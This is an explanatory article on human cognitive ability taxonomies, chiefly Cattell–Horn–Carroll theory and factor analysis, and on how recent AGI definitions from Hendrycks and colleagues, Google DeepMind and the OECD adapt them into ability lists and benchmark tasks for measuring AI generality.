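# Human cognitive ability taxonomies as a measure of AI generality

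## Where human ability taxonomies come from

A taxonomy of cognitive abilities classifies the mental skills in which people differ, such as reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. Psychologists have built such taxonomies for about a century, mostly from large groups' scores on many short tests. The best known today is Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges abilities on three levels, from specific skills at the bottom to a single general factor at the top. It guides the design of most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time.

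Since 2025, several groups of AI researchers have used these taxonomies to measure how general an AI system is, meaning how much of the range of human mental ability it covers. The best-known attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), derives ten domains from CHC theory and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the level it defines as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The meaning of these percentages depends in part on how psychologists arrived at their list of abilities.

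### From test scores to factors

They started from tables of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how far the people who do well on one test also do well on another. Suppose that a thousand adults take six tests. Two of them, vocabulary and general information, draw on knowledge. Two call for reasoning: continuing a number series, and choosing the missing piece of a pattern (a "matrix"). The last two, crossing out a given letter and matching pairs of numbers, are easy but timed. The correlations, invented for this example, are these:

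| | Vocabulary | Information | Number series | Matrices | Letter crossing | Number matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Information | 0.64 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number series | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Matrices | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Letter crossing | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
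| Number matching | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Correlations between real ability tests are also positive, and psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman analysed the correlations among school-like tasks and attributed the pattern to a single general ability that influences every test.

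Factor analysis is the statistical method for checking ideas of this kind. It models each test score as an unobserved variable (a factor) multiplied by a number called the loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. If two tests share one factor and nothing else, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If one factor produced the whole table above, the vocabulary–information correlation times the series–matrices correlation would equal the vocabulary–series correlation times the information–matrices correlation, because both products multiply the same four loadings. The first product is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 and the second is 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, so one factor is not enough to explain the table.

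A model with three factors fits the correlations exactly. Each pair of tests has its own factor, and each test loads 0.8 on that factor, which gives a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 within the pair. The lower correlations across pairs imply that the knowledge and reasoning factors correlate at 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75, and that speed correlates with each of them at 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.50. The analyst chooses the names "knowledge", "reasoning" and "speed" by looking at which tests load on each factor.

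The correlations between these three factors are also positive, so the analyst can repeat the procedure one level up. A single higher factor, with loadings of about 0.87 on knowledge, 0.87 on reasoning and 0.58 on speed, reproduces all three correlations. This is the general factor, g. In the invented table, it accounts for 39% of the variance (the spread in people's scores). The psychologist Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, says that CHC theory and its forerunners agree on a range of 30–70%.

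Real tables are much less tidy, and the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep and which small loadings to ignore. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, reports that Carroll regarded this work as a blend of art and science. Carroll thought that two tests that do not correlate probably involve different mental processes, but that it is much less safe to infer from a correlation that the processes are the same.

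Factor analysis also cannot detect abilities that all people share equally, because it identifies only the ways in which people differ. If a seventh test were added that all thousand adults passed, such as recognising their own name, their scores would not vary. The test would therefore correlate with none of the others, and no factor could represent the ability, however much mental processing it takes. This is one reason to doubt that the resulting taxonomy carries over to machines.

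### Cattell, Horn and Carroll

Cattell, who studied under Spearman, replaced the single general ability with two. Fluid intelligence (Gf) is the ability to solve new problems without a ready method from past learning. Crystallized intelligence (Gc) is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired through education and experience. Horn, who worked with Cattell, added other abilities, including processing speed, short-term memory, visual processing, and long-term storage and retrieval.

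Carroll took a different approach from Horn. Beginning in 1981, he collected several hundred datasets from earlier studies and reanalysed them all with a common procedure. He published the results in 1993 as *Human Cognitive Abilities*, which Horn compared to Mendeleev's periodic table. Kaufman (2021), in *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, notes that the two men's approaches yielded essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities. This agreement counts in favour of the list, although both men worked with the kinds of test that psychologists had chosen to write.

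Test publishing did much to bring about the merger of the two schemes. Carroll and Horn met the test author Richard Woodcock in Dallas in March 1986, and the meeting led to a revised Woodcock–Johnson battery, the first individually given test organised along the lines of Horn's list. McGrew, a younger colleague of both theorists who later co-wrote the AGI definition, proposed an integrated framework in 1997. In 1999 Woodcock got Horn and Carroll to accept the joint name, mainly so that teams working on two overlapping test projects could talk to each other. McGrew compares the merger to an arranged marriage and reports that both men were soon annoyed by the suggestion that they had agreed on a theory.

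Cattell, Horn and Carroll disagreed about g. Horn considered it a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information, though he wrote that it could be a mathematical artifact. Cattell took a position between theirs, proposing several general capacities instead of one. McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories", but the singular is still the usual term and the one AI researchers cite.

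In its usual form the taxonomy has three levels, or strata. At the top is g. The middle level holds the broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning or visual processing. Under each broad ability come narrow ones: induction and deduction belong to fluid reasoning, for example, and spatial scanning and visual memory to visual processing. The psychologists Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew published the most recent full revision in 2018, and MindHub's *Intelligence Theory*, a page from McGrew's own institute, presents it as the current version. They split the old ability of long-term storage and retrieval into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency, and added emotional intelligence. Liu and Xie (2024), in *The non-Cattell-Horn-Carroll (non-CHC) Model of Ancillary Broad and Narrow Abilities*, count 18 broad and 91 narrow abilities in it and group the broad ones as follows:

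| Group | Broad ability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems, abstract thinking |
| | Working memory (Gwm) | Holding and manipulating information for a short time |
| | Learning efficiency (Gl) | Learning and storing new information over minutes to years |
| | Visual processing (Gv) | Perceiving, analysing and manipulating visual information |
| | Auditory processing (Ga) | The same for sound |
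| Knowledge | Crystallized intelligence (Gc) | Knowledge and skill from education and experience |
| | Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Specialised knowledge of a field |
| | Reading and writing (Grw) | Competence with written language |
| | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematical and numerical knowledge |
| Speed and fluency | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Calling up stored information easily |
| | Processing speed (Gs) | Speed on cognitive tasks |
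| | Reaction and decision time (Gt) | Speed of responding to a stimulus and deciding |
| Other or tentative | Psychomotor speed (Gps) | Speed of bodily movement |
| | Psychomotor abilities (Gp) | Precision, coordination and strength of movement |
| | Olfactory abilities (Go) | Extracting information from smells |
| | Tactile abilities (Gh) | Extracting information from touch |
| | Kinesthetic abilities (Gk) | Sensing the body's position and movement |
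| | Emotional intelligence (Gei) | Perceiving and understanding emotions, and using them |

The number of broad abilities in the model is not settled. Kaufman describes a recent diagram with 17, three of them unconfirmed. Applied work often uses far fewer. For example, the school-mathematics study *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) lists about eight and leaves out movement, touch and smell.

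### Normed scores

A tester needs norms to judge where a person stands on any of these abilities. A raw score of 34 out of 50 is hard to interpret alone, because the items might be easy or hard. The publisher therefore gives the test to a large sample and expresses every later score as a position within that sample. On the usual IQ scale, the sample's average becomes 100 and one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) becomes 15 points. If the sample averaged 28 with a standard deviation of 6, a raw score of 34 becomes 115, which is higher than about 84% of the sample if scores follow a bell curve.

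A good norm sample is expensive to collect. McGrew reports that the sample for the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson included 8,818 people aged from 2 to over 90, matched to the 2000 US census by region, community size, sex, race, education and occupation.

The choice of sample can greatly change the score that the same answers receive. Testers normally compare people with others of their own age, so the average 80-year-old scores 100 by construction. Kaufman reports that when people aged 75 to 90 are compared with young adults instead, they average somewhere between the mid-60s and the low 80s in reasoning and speed. Much of that range carries the label "borderline intellectual functioning".

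Normed scores and factors therefore both come from differences between people. If better schooling enabled everyone to answer ten more items correctly on a long test, the correlations would stay the same, and so would the factors. After the next norming, the average score would again be 100. Neither norming nor factor analysis measures an amount of reasoning or memory the way a scale measures weight in kilograms.

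### How well supported are the broad abilities?

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and they cite Wasserman (2019) and Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) on its strengths and limitations. The debate in that literature is largely about the theory's middle level, from which AI researchers have taken their domains.

Canivez and like-minded researchers accept that tests measure g reliably but doubt that scores on the broad abilities add much to it. In the invented table, for example, summing the vocabulary and information results gives a "knowledge" score. About 59% of the variance in that score reflects g, 22% is specific to the two tests, and only 20% reflects knowledge as distinct from g (figures are rounded). A psychologist who tells a client "your knowledge is weaker than your reasoning" is relying on that 20%. The corresponding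 share for the speed score is 52%, so the strength of the objection depends on the ability. On real test batteries, these critics find such shares so small that they advise psychologists to stop interpreting broad scores.

McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, reply that the critics' choice of statistical model determines the result in advance. In the critics' bifactor model, g acts directly on every test, and the model attributes as much of the variance as possible to g and the remainder to the broad abilities. In a hierarchical model, like the one above, g acts through the broad abilities. Studies of school achievement that use the hierarchical model find that some broad abilities help to predict reading or mathematics even after accounting for g.

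They also object to treating g as a cause. They argue that the primary fact is the positive manifold, and that a general ability is one interpretation of it. Another is that many separate processes interact and support one another, in which case g resembles an engine's horsepower, which summarises how the parts work together but doesn't drive any of them. To see what the data look like without g, they drew a network of tests from the fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson, using the norm sample aged 9 to 19. Each link represented the correlation between two tests after controlling for all the others. The tests still clustered into the main CHC abilities, with working memory and the control of attention near the centre.

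This is decent evidence that the clusters do not depend on assuming g. It does not address another complaint, that the same researchers designed the Woodcock–Johnson around the theory and then used its data to confirm the theory. McGrew, who helped write the battery, grants that the criticism had substance in the early years but considers it moot now. The best support for his view is an analysis that combined data from six test batteries and more than 3,900 people, in which the CHC classification held for all but one of 66 tests.

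The broad abilities peak at different ages, which is further evidence that they are not just g under several names. In the Wechsler adult data that Kaufman reviews, processing speed peaks at about 16, a mixture of reasoning and visual processing peaks in the mid-20s, and verbal knowledge keeps growing through late middle age. The curves look more alike in old age. Over twelve years, the oldest groups lost 0.56 of a standard deviation in speed and 0.39 in knowledge.

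There are probably several separable abilities, but their number and exact boundaries are less certain. When McGrew reanalysed 46 Woodcock–Johnson tests, one model gave two distinct speed factors, but these had to be merged in two other models of the same data. Liu and Xie cite a 2012 study in which a rival model, built on verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities, fitted a large American dataset, Project TALENT, better than CHC theory did. Critics also say that CHC theory explains little about how the mind works and makes few predictions that could prove it wrong. This seems right, and is roughly what one should expect of a taxonomy.

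### Abilities instead of tasks

AI researchers already had hundreds of benchmarks, but in a 2014 lecture, published as Hernández-Orallo (2016) in *AI Evaluation*, the Valencia computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argued that measuring performance on tasks is not enough to evaluate a general system. AI research had mostly pursued machines that perform tasks for which a human would need intelligence, and its tests checked how well they performed them. But engineers can build a great deal of knowledge about a task into a system, which then does the task "without featuring intelligence". On this view, the credit for beating Garry Kasparov belongs to the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue. Averaging over many tasks does not solve the problem, because the average only describes performance on that collection of tasks under the evaluator's weights. It is the sum of p(μ) × R(μ),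 where R(μ) is the system's expected result on task μ and p(μ) is the weight given to that task. This is enough for a specialised product, whose buyer knows which tasks matter. A general system has to cope with problems it has never met, so Hernández-Orallo wanted to test what it can do or learn to do, using exercises chosen to represent an ability. He considered taking these exercises from psychologists' tests of humans, from their tests of animals, and from problems generated using the mathematics of computation, whose difficulty an evaluator can work out without first testing people.

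## Which abilities the AI schemes include

In 2021 Songül Tolan, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compiled an early list of cognitive abilities to estimate which occupations AI research was likely to affect. They linked 59 kinds of work task to 14 abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. They took the abilities from research on humans, animals and machines: memory; sensorimotor interaction; visual processing; auditory processing; attention and search; planning and acting; comprehension and expression; communication; emotion and self-control; navigation; learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning; mind modelling and social interaction; and metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking. They did not use the list to define how much of each ability a general system would need.

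### The ten domains of the AGI definition

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills, at least equal those of a well-educated adult. They compare the AI with one such adult rather than with everything educated people collectively know. This adult is unusually accomplished, however, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, from multivariate calculus to repeating a drum rhythm. Many university graduates would fall short of that.

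"A Definition of AGI" leaves economic value out of its definition. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all work better and more cheaply than people, and it notes that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. It also excludes specialised know-how that is valuable mainly at work, which is probably why no item tests computer programming, even though AI systems now write a great deal of software.

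Hendrycks and colleagues start from CHC theory because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence and psychologists already have tests for its parts. They test narrow abilities because a system can often use a strength to get around a weakness on a broad task, which is harder to do on a narrow one. Each domain counts for ten points out of 100. The table shows how each domain's points are divided and which CHC broad abilities Hendrycks and colleagues name as its counterparts.

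| Domain | Parts, with points | CHC broad ability | Change from CHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | Gc, Gkn | Two abilities merged |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Grw | Kept |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | Gq | Kept, with some reasoning from Gf |
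| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Gf | Last three parts added |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, cross-modal 2 | Gwm | Kept; long videos and navigation added |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 | Gl | Kept, with more stress on retention |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | Gr | Hallucinations added |
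| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | Gv | Image and video generation added |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetic coding 1, rhythm 1, music 1 | Ga | Voice quality added |
| Speed | Ten speed tests, 1 each | Gs, Gt, a little of Gps | Three abilities merged |
| No domain | – | Gp, Go, Gh, Gk, Gei | Dropped |

The ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues closely match CHC theory at the level of broad abilities, drawing on 13 of the 18 in its 2018 revision. Four of the five missing abilities concern movement, touch, smell and the sense of bodily position. They leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. The fifth is emotional intelligence, small parts of which appear in other domains.

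The scheme also leaves out the general factor and gives reasoning the same ten points as every other ability. In people, scores on fluid reasoning tests predict results on most other tests, which might justify giving reasoning extra weight, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this correlation need not hold for AI systems.

The resemblance is weaker among the narrow abilities. The appendices to the definition name 46 of them, about half of the 91 that Liu and Xie count. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists vocabulary under crystallized intelligence, and foreign languages, sign language, lip-reading and mechanical knowledge under domain-specific knowledge. None of these has its own item in the AGI definition. The definition's general knowledge domain consists of common sense, culture, and subjects from the American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary school pupils take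 for university credit. A "well-educated" person in this domain is therefore close to someone who did well at a good American high school. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

Several items have no counterpart among the narrow CHC abilities. The most notable are theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), planning, adaptation (discovering a hidden sorting rule from feedback and dropping it when it changes), avoiding hallucinations, and the quality of the system's voice. Together they are worth 11 points.

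There is a good case for adding some of these abilities. In one theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. Nearly every adult would get this right, and nearly every adult can speak in a natural voice, so factor analysis, which relies on differences between people, cannot detect either ability. A machine can lack either one, so a list meant for machines has to include abilities that nearly all people share.

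Avoiding hallucinations fits the scheme less well. A hallucination is an invented fact, such as an account of Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as imprecise retrieval and group it with retrieval fluency, which is typically tested by asking for as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. But a system that produces ideas easily may also produce false ones easily, and a single retrieval score would not separate fluency from accuracy.

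Image generation has a CHC label, but the fit is loose. Hendrycks and colleagues relate it to imagery, the ability to picture something in the mind. They test it by having the system produce pictures and, for full marks, short videos such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. No well-educated adult could produce that video unaided. They admit that the task is not a direct analogue of a human ability, and say they include it because turning abstract concepts into new images is critical to general intelligence in the modern era. That reason is hard to derive from CHC theory or from their own definition, though it may be a reasonable view of what an AI system ought to do.

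The separation of memory storage from memory retrieval follows the 2018 revision, which split the older combined ability. According to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, the split was made because of evidence that learning efficiency (Gl) and retrieval fluency (Gr) were distinct. The network analysis by McGrew and colleagues supported separating retrieval fluency from the combined ability but raised questions about the measurement and validity of learning efficiency.

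Hendrycks and colleagues also change the meaning of Gl. They call it "long-term storage" instead of learning efficiency, and they test whether the system still has the information in a new session, usually after 48 hours' worth of other experience. The doubts about learning efficiency therefore matter less here, because it is sensible to test whether a machine retains anything at all, however the human factors divide. They probably included the domain as much because of a known shortcoming of language models as because of CHC theory.

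### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

On the website for the AGI definition, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the ten domains into acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. The last two groups resemble executive functions and generation, two of the ten abilities in the taxonomy that Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five months later in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts, including the AGI definition, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition. They also set a plainer educational standard for the human comparison group: a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

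Burnell and colleagues took their list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Patient studies can reveal distinctions that factor analysis misses. Some people with amnesia can still learn a new skill although they cannot learn new facts. This is evidence that the two kinds of learning are separate, even if all healthy people were equally good at both. They therefore list learning a skill separately from other kinds of learning.

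They call their domains faculties. Eight are basic, and two are composites that require several of the others at once.

| Faculty | Main abilities | Nearest part of the AGI definition |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Vision, hearing, text, combining the senses | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Text, speech, movement, computer control, tool use, thought | Writing, voice, pointer control |
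| Attention | Capacity, selective focus, noticing the unexpected | No domain |
| Learning | Forming concepts; learning by association, reward, observation and practice; learning languages | Part of memory storage |
| Memory | Facts, events, skills, intentions, forgetting | General knowledge, memory storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | Deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical, mathematical | Deduction, induction, mathematics |
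| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | No domain; avoiding hallucinations comes closest |
| Executive functions | Goals, planning, inhibition, flexibility, resolving conflicts, working memory | Planning, adaptation, working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Fluid reasoning; mathematical, algorithmic and everyday problems; scientific discovery | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
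| Social cognition (composite) | Reading social cues, theory of mind, social skills | Theory of mind |

Attention, metacognition, executive functions and learning have no domains of their own in the AGI definition, though parts of them appear there under other names. Burnell and colleagues describe attention as a balance between ignoring distractions and staying alert to changes that matter. Hendrycks and colleagues mention attention in defining both reasoning and working memory. They also use the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Psychologists usually treat this task as a test of attention and inhibition, but the AGI definition uses it to test how quickly a system can name things.

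Metacognition includes calibrating confidence, so that when a system is 80% sure of its answers, about 80% of them are right. It also includes noticing one's errors and remembering where information came from. Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues count as faulty retrieval would presumably belong here. A system that can tell when it does not know something can say so instead of inventing an answer.

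The two schemes disagree more deeply about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give it three domains (working memory, storage and retrieval), which make up 30 of the 100 points. Burnell and colleagues regard "short-term" and "long-term" memory as mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not share. They ask only how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. They place working memory under the executive functions because manipulating information in pursuit of a goal also takes attention and sometimes reasoning. They also treat learning as a separate faculty, so failing to take in a new fact counts as a failure of learning and losing a fact already learned counts as a failure of memory. They concede that learning and memory may be hard to separate in practice.

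They explain the composite faculties by saying that abilities interact, so testers have to examine them together as well as separately. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that abilities interact, noting for instance that understanding a film requires hearing, vision and working memory. But they don't mark any of their domains as composite, so one underlying weakness can lower scores in several domains.

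Burnell and colleagues deliberately left some abilities out of their list of faculties. They would measure speed across all the faculties rather than as a separate one, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They omit creativity because the quality of an original work is so subjective, and because flexible thinking, knowledge and problem solving already cover much of what creativity involves. They describe image generation as something AI systems can do and humans cannot, and leave it for future versions of the taxonomy, whereas the AGI definition gives three points for image generation.

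People take in text through their eyes or fingers, whereas a language model receives it directly as a sequence of symbols. Burnell and colleagues make one exception for machines by counting this as a form of perception, and say an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page.

Burnell and colleagues call their list of ten faculties a starting point and a hypothesis. They expect that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they say that researchers still have to demonstrate this connection. Their list has broader coverage than the CHC-based list, but they offer no analysis of test scores showing that the ten faculties are distinct. CHC theory has a good deal of such evidence for its own abilities, at least in humans.

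An evaluator might also prefer the CHC-based list because more of its tests exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that announced the taxonomy, Burnell and Kelly (2026) name five faculties where the gap in evaluations is largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The first four are the ones with no domain in the AGI definition, which covers social cognition mostly through two points for theory of mind. This suggests that the definition's choice of abilities partly reflects which tests were available.

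### The OECD's nine domains

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of its mostly wealthy member countries, released its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers in June 2025. The indicators cover nine domains: vision; language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; manipulation (handling objects); robotic intelligence; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. Each domain has a five-level scale, with the capabilities that are hardest for AI at the top. The indicators took five years to develop, and 32 experts wrote the chapters of the underlying technical report.

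CHC theory was available to the project, since Kyllonen had reviewed it in a chapter on human ability taxonomies, but the published list of domains looks quite different. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that the domains are meant to represent the full range of abilities that people use in job tasks. That would explain why two of the nine involve robots and handling objects, and why reaction time and musical judgement have no domain. Creativity has one, although Burnell and colleagues left it out because it is difficult to measure.

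In a later paper, the OECD compares the nine domains with the requirements of occupations and calculates an "AI Capability Gap" for each occupation. A smaller gap means that current systems are closer to meeting the job's demands. Tolan and colleagues used their 14 abilities in much the same way.

The OECD (2025) describes the published scales as a beta version, so the list may change. The technical report contains a draft indicator for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release. None of the other lists includes consciousness, which most researchers would probably not call an ability.

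### Social understanding across the lists

The weight given to social understanding depends on the choice of list. In CHC theory it's marginal. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists "knowledge of behavioral content" as one of seven narrow abilities under domain-specific knowledge, and the 2018 revision of CHC adds emotional intelligence as a tentative broad ability. Tolan and colleagues count mind modelling and social interaction together as one of 14 abilities, and list communication and emotional self-control separately. Social interaction is one of the OECD's nine domains.

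The AGI definition gives theory of mind two points out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say other domains also cover interpersonal skills, since the common-sense items include a little empathy and the visual items include recognising emotions in faces. Their definition has no item for cooperating or negotiating. Burnell and colleagues list both under social cognition, along with persuasion and deception, which they note could be harmful capabilities.

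Suppose a system matched educated adults at everything except understanding people. Under the AGI definition, it would lose the two points for theory of mind. A strict grader might also withhold the two points for common sense, which allow no partial credit, and two of the four for visual perception. The system would still score between 94% and 98%. On the OECD's scales, it would rate low in one of nine domains. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, it would fall behind people in one of ten faculties, which Burnell and colleagues consider enough to show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

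Planning has a similar history. Tolan and colleagues combine it with acting in one of their 14 entries, and it is worth one percentage point in the AGI definition. Google DeepMind's taxonomy lists it as one of six executive functions and as a step in problem solving. Burnell and colleagues expect a system without planning ability to struggle with any long, multi-step task. Such a system could still score 99% on the AGI definition, provided its poor planning did not lower its scores on the other items.

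## Turning an ability into a test for a machine

The appendices to the AGI definition turn each narrow ability into something a grader can check. Most entries have a short description and a few example questions, and many add a published dataset (a fixed set of questions with known answers) and a pass mark. Some tasks come almost unchanged from tests for people, while others use benchmarks that AI researchers had already built. The method varies between abilities, as in the cases of induction, adaptation and reading comprehension.

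### Three abilities, from human test to machine task

Induction means discovering the rule behind what one observes. Psychologists often test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938. The solver looks at a grid of figures with the last one missing, works out how the figures change along the rows and columns, and chooses the missing figure from several options. A very easy puzzle of this kind, made up for illustration and put into words, might look like this:

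| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 circle | 2 squares | 3 triangles |
| 1 square | 2 triangles | 3 circles |
| 1 triangle | 2 circles | ? |

The answer is three squares. Every row contains all three shapes, and the number of shapes rises from left to right.

Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of Raven puzzles, each in a visual and a verbal version. The visual and verbal versions are worth two points each, and full marks require a result at or above the 90th percentile of a human population. They do not specify whether those people solved the puzzles as pictures or as words.

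The test of adaptation is based on one for people, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The tester lays out four cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and the person matches each new card to one of the four. The tester says only whether the match is right. After a run of correct matches, the tester changes the matching rule without saying so, for example from colour to shape. Someone who keeps sorting by colour is having trouble letting go of the old rule.

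Hendrycks and colleagues count fewer than 15 errors on this test as sufficient for an AI system. Some errors are unavoidable, because nobody can know the rule has changed until a match fails. Suppose there are three possible rules, which always point to different cards, and the rule changes five times. A perfect reasoner makes one error on average while finding the first rule. After each change, it makes one error that reveals the change and, half the time, another in choosing between the two remaining rules. That makes 1 + 5 × 1.5 = 8.5 errors on average, so a limit of 15 would leave room for five or six avoidable errors.

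In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapt the card-matching test for language models. They show the cards as images or written descriptions, change the rule after five correct matches in a row, and stop after six rules or 64 attempts. Because a language model retains nothing between requests, they send it the history of its earlier moves each time. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of attempts the system needed, so ten attempts give 0.5. Eleven human participants averaged 0.78 without a written history and 0.84 with one. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the history does not weaken the test, because it never states the current rule and the model still has to infer it. The small human gain suggests that the difficulty lies partly in remembering earlier cards, as well as in inferring the rule, although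 eleven people are too few to be sure.

Reading comprehension has no single famous original. Tests for people generally have them read a passage and answer questions about it, and the machine task is the same in outline. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into three levels, worth one point each:

- **Sentence.** The system reads that a trophy would not fit in a suitcase "because it was too large" and says what was too large. More than 85% on WinoGrande, a large collection of similar puzzles, strongly suggests proficiency.
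- **Paragraph.** The system explains, for example, why people call Mars the Red Planet. It must exceed 85% on CoQA (questions in the form of a conversation), 90% on ReCoRD (questions that need common sense) and 80% on LAMBADA (predicting a word from the wider passage).
- **Document.** The system finds the length of a battery warranty in a product manual. More than 55% on LongBench v2, a test with long texts, suggests proficiency. The system should also hallucinate less than 1% of the time on a test from the company Vectara, because a good reader notices when a document does not contain the answer.

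These datasets come from AI research, not from psychologists' test batteries. LAMBADA is especially similar to a language model's training task, which is predicting the next word.

### Tasks instead of datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks and treat datasets only as evidence that a system can do them. They point out that automatic tests usually don't cover everything they are meant to measure. A system might pass WinoGrande by exploiting associations between words and still misread a contract. So they "usually" regard passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability. This approach also lets graders switch to better tests as they appear, which should help the definition outlast any particular benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders can therefore give the same system different scores.

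Their appendices follow the principle unevenly. For theory of mind and planning, the named benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient. For deduction, however, 86% on LogiQA 2.0 is sufficient, as are good results on the Wisconsin test and on Advanced Placement exams, "subject to memorization and robustness checks". So much depends on those checks, but the appendices only briefly suggest rephrasing the questions or asking similar but distinct ones.

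There is some evidence from ARC-AGI that the distinction between dataset and task matters in practice. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues relate their induction task to it. In the original version of ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) tested five models on five dimensions of understanding these puzzles, including defining the rule and inverting it. The models produced the correct output grid for 63–89% of the puzzles but succeeded on all five dimensions for only 21–58%.

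Part of that drop is arithmetic. A system that gets each of five questions right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 44% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative. Gemini and Claude did about equally well on output grids, the standard score, but Gemini was 20.6 percentage points ahead when all five dimensions had to be right.

### Pictures and words

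Researchers can give a language model a Raven puzzle as an image or as text, and the two versions may not test the same ability. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes a well-known conversion in which the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues replaced each figure with a list of attributes such as type, size and colour. This arguably preserves the reasoning the puzzle requires. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) objects that the conversion solves part of the puzzle for the model, and cites a study in which models improved greatly once the researchers encoded the shapes, colours and positions in language.

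The objection seems right. Someone solving the puzzle about circles and squares from a picture would have to notice that the number of shapes matters and their position within each cell does not. The description "2 circles" gives the number and leaves out the position, so the solver no longer has to work out which one matters.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that ten models generally did better with text than with images on all three of their tests. Two were versions of Raven's and the Wisconsin test, and the third measures spatial working memory. In the third, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening ones known to be empty. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them. The text added no information about the game, so GPT-5 probably had trouble extracting the information from the images.

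They also tried to separate failures of the tested ability from failures to read the display. They counted naming a box that does not exist as a reading failure, and reopening an empty box as a failure to keep track. Most of the stronger models' errors were failures to keep track. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since a system that misreads which boxes are open will also reopen empty ones.

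People showed the reverse pattern on Raven puzzles. Nine participants solved about 43% of the text puzzles in multiple-choice form, whereas the average reported for people on the image puzzles is 81%. The text puzzles were not translations of the image puzzles, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a grader still needs to know which version the human population took, because GPT-5's score of 54% on the text puzzles is above the human figure for text but well below the one for images.

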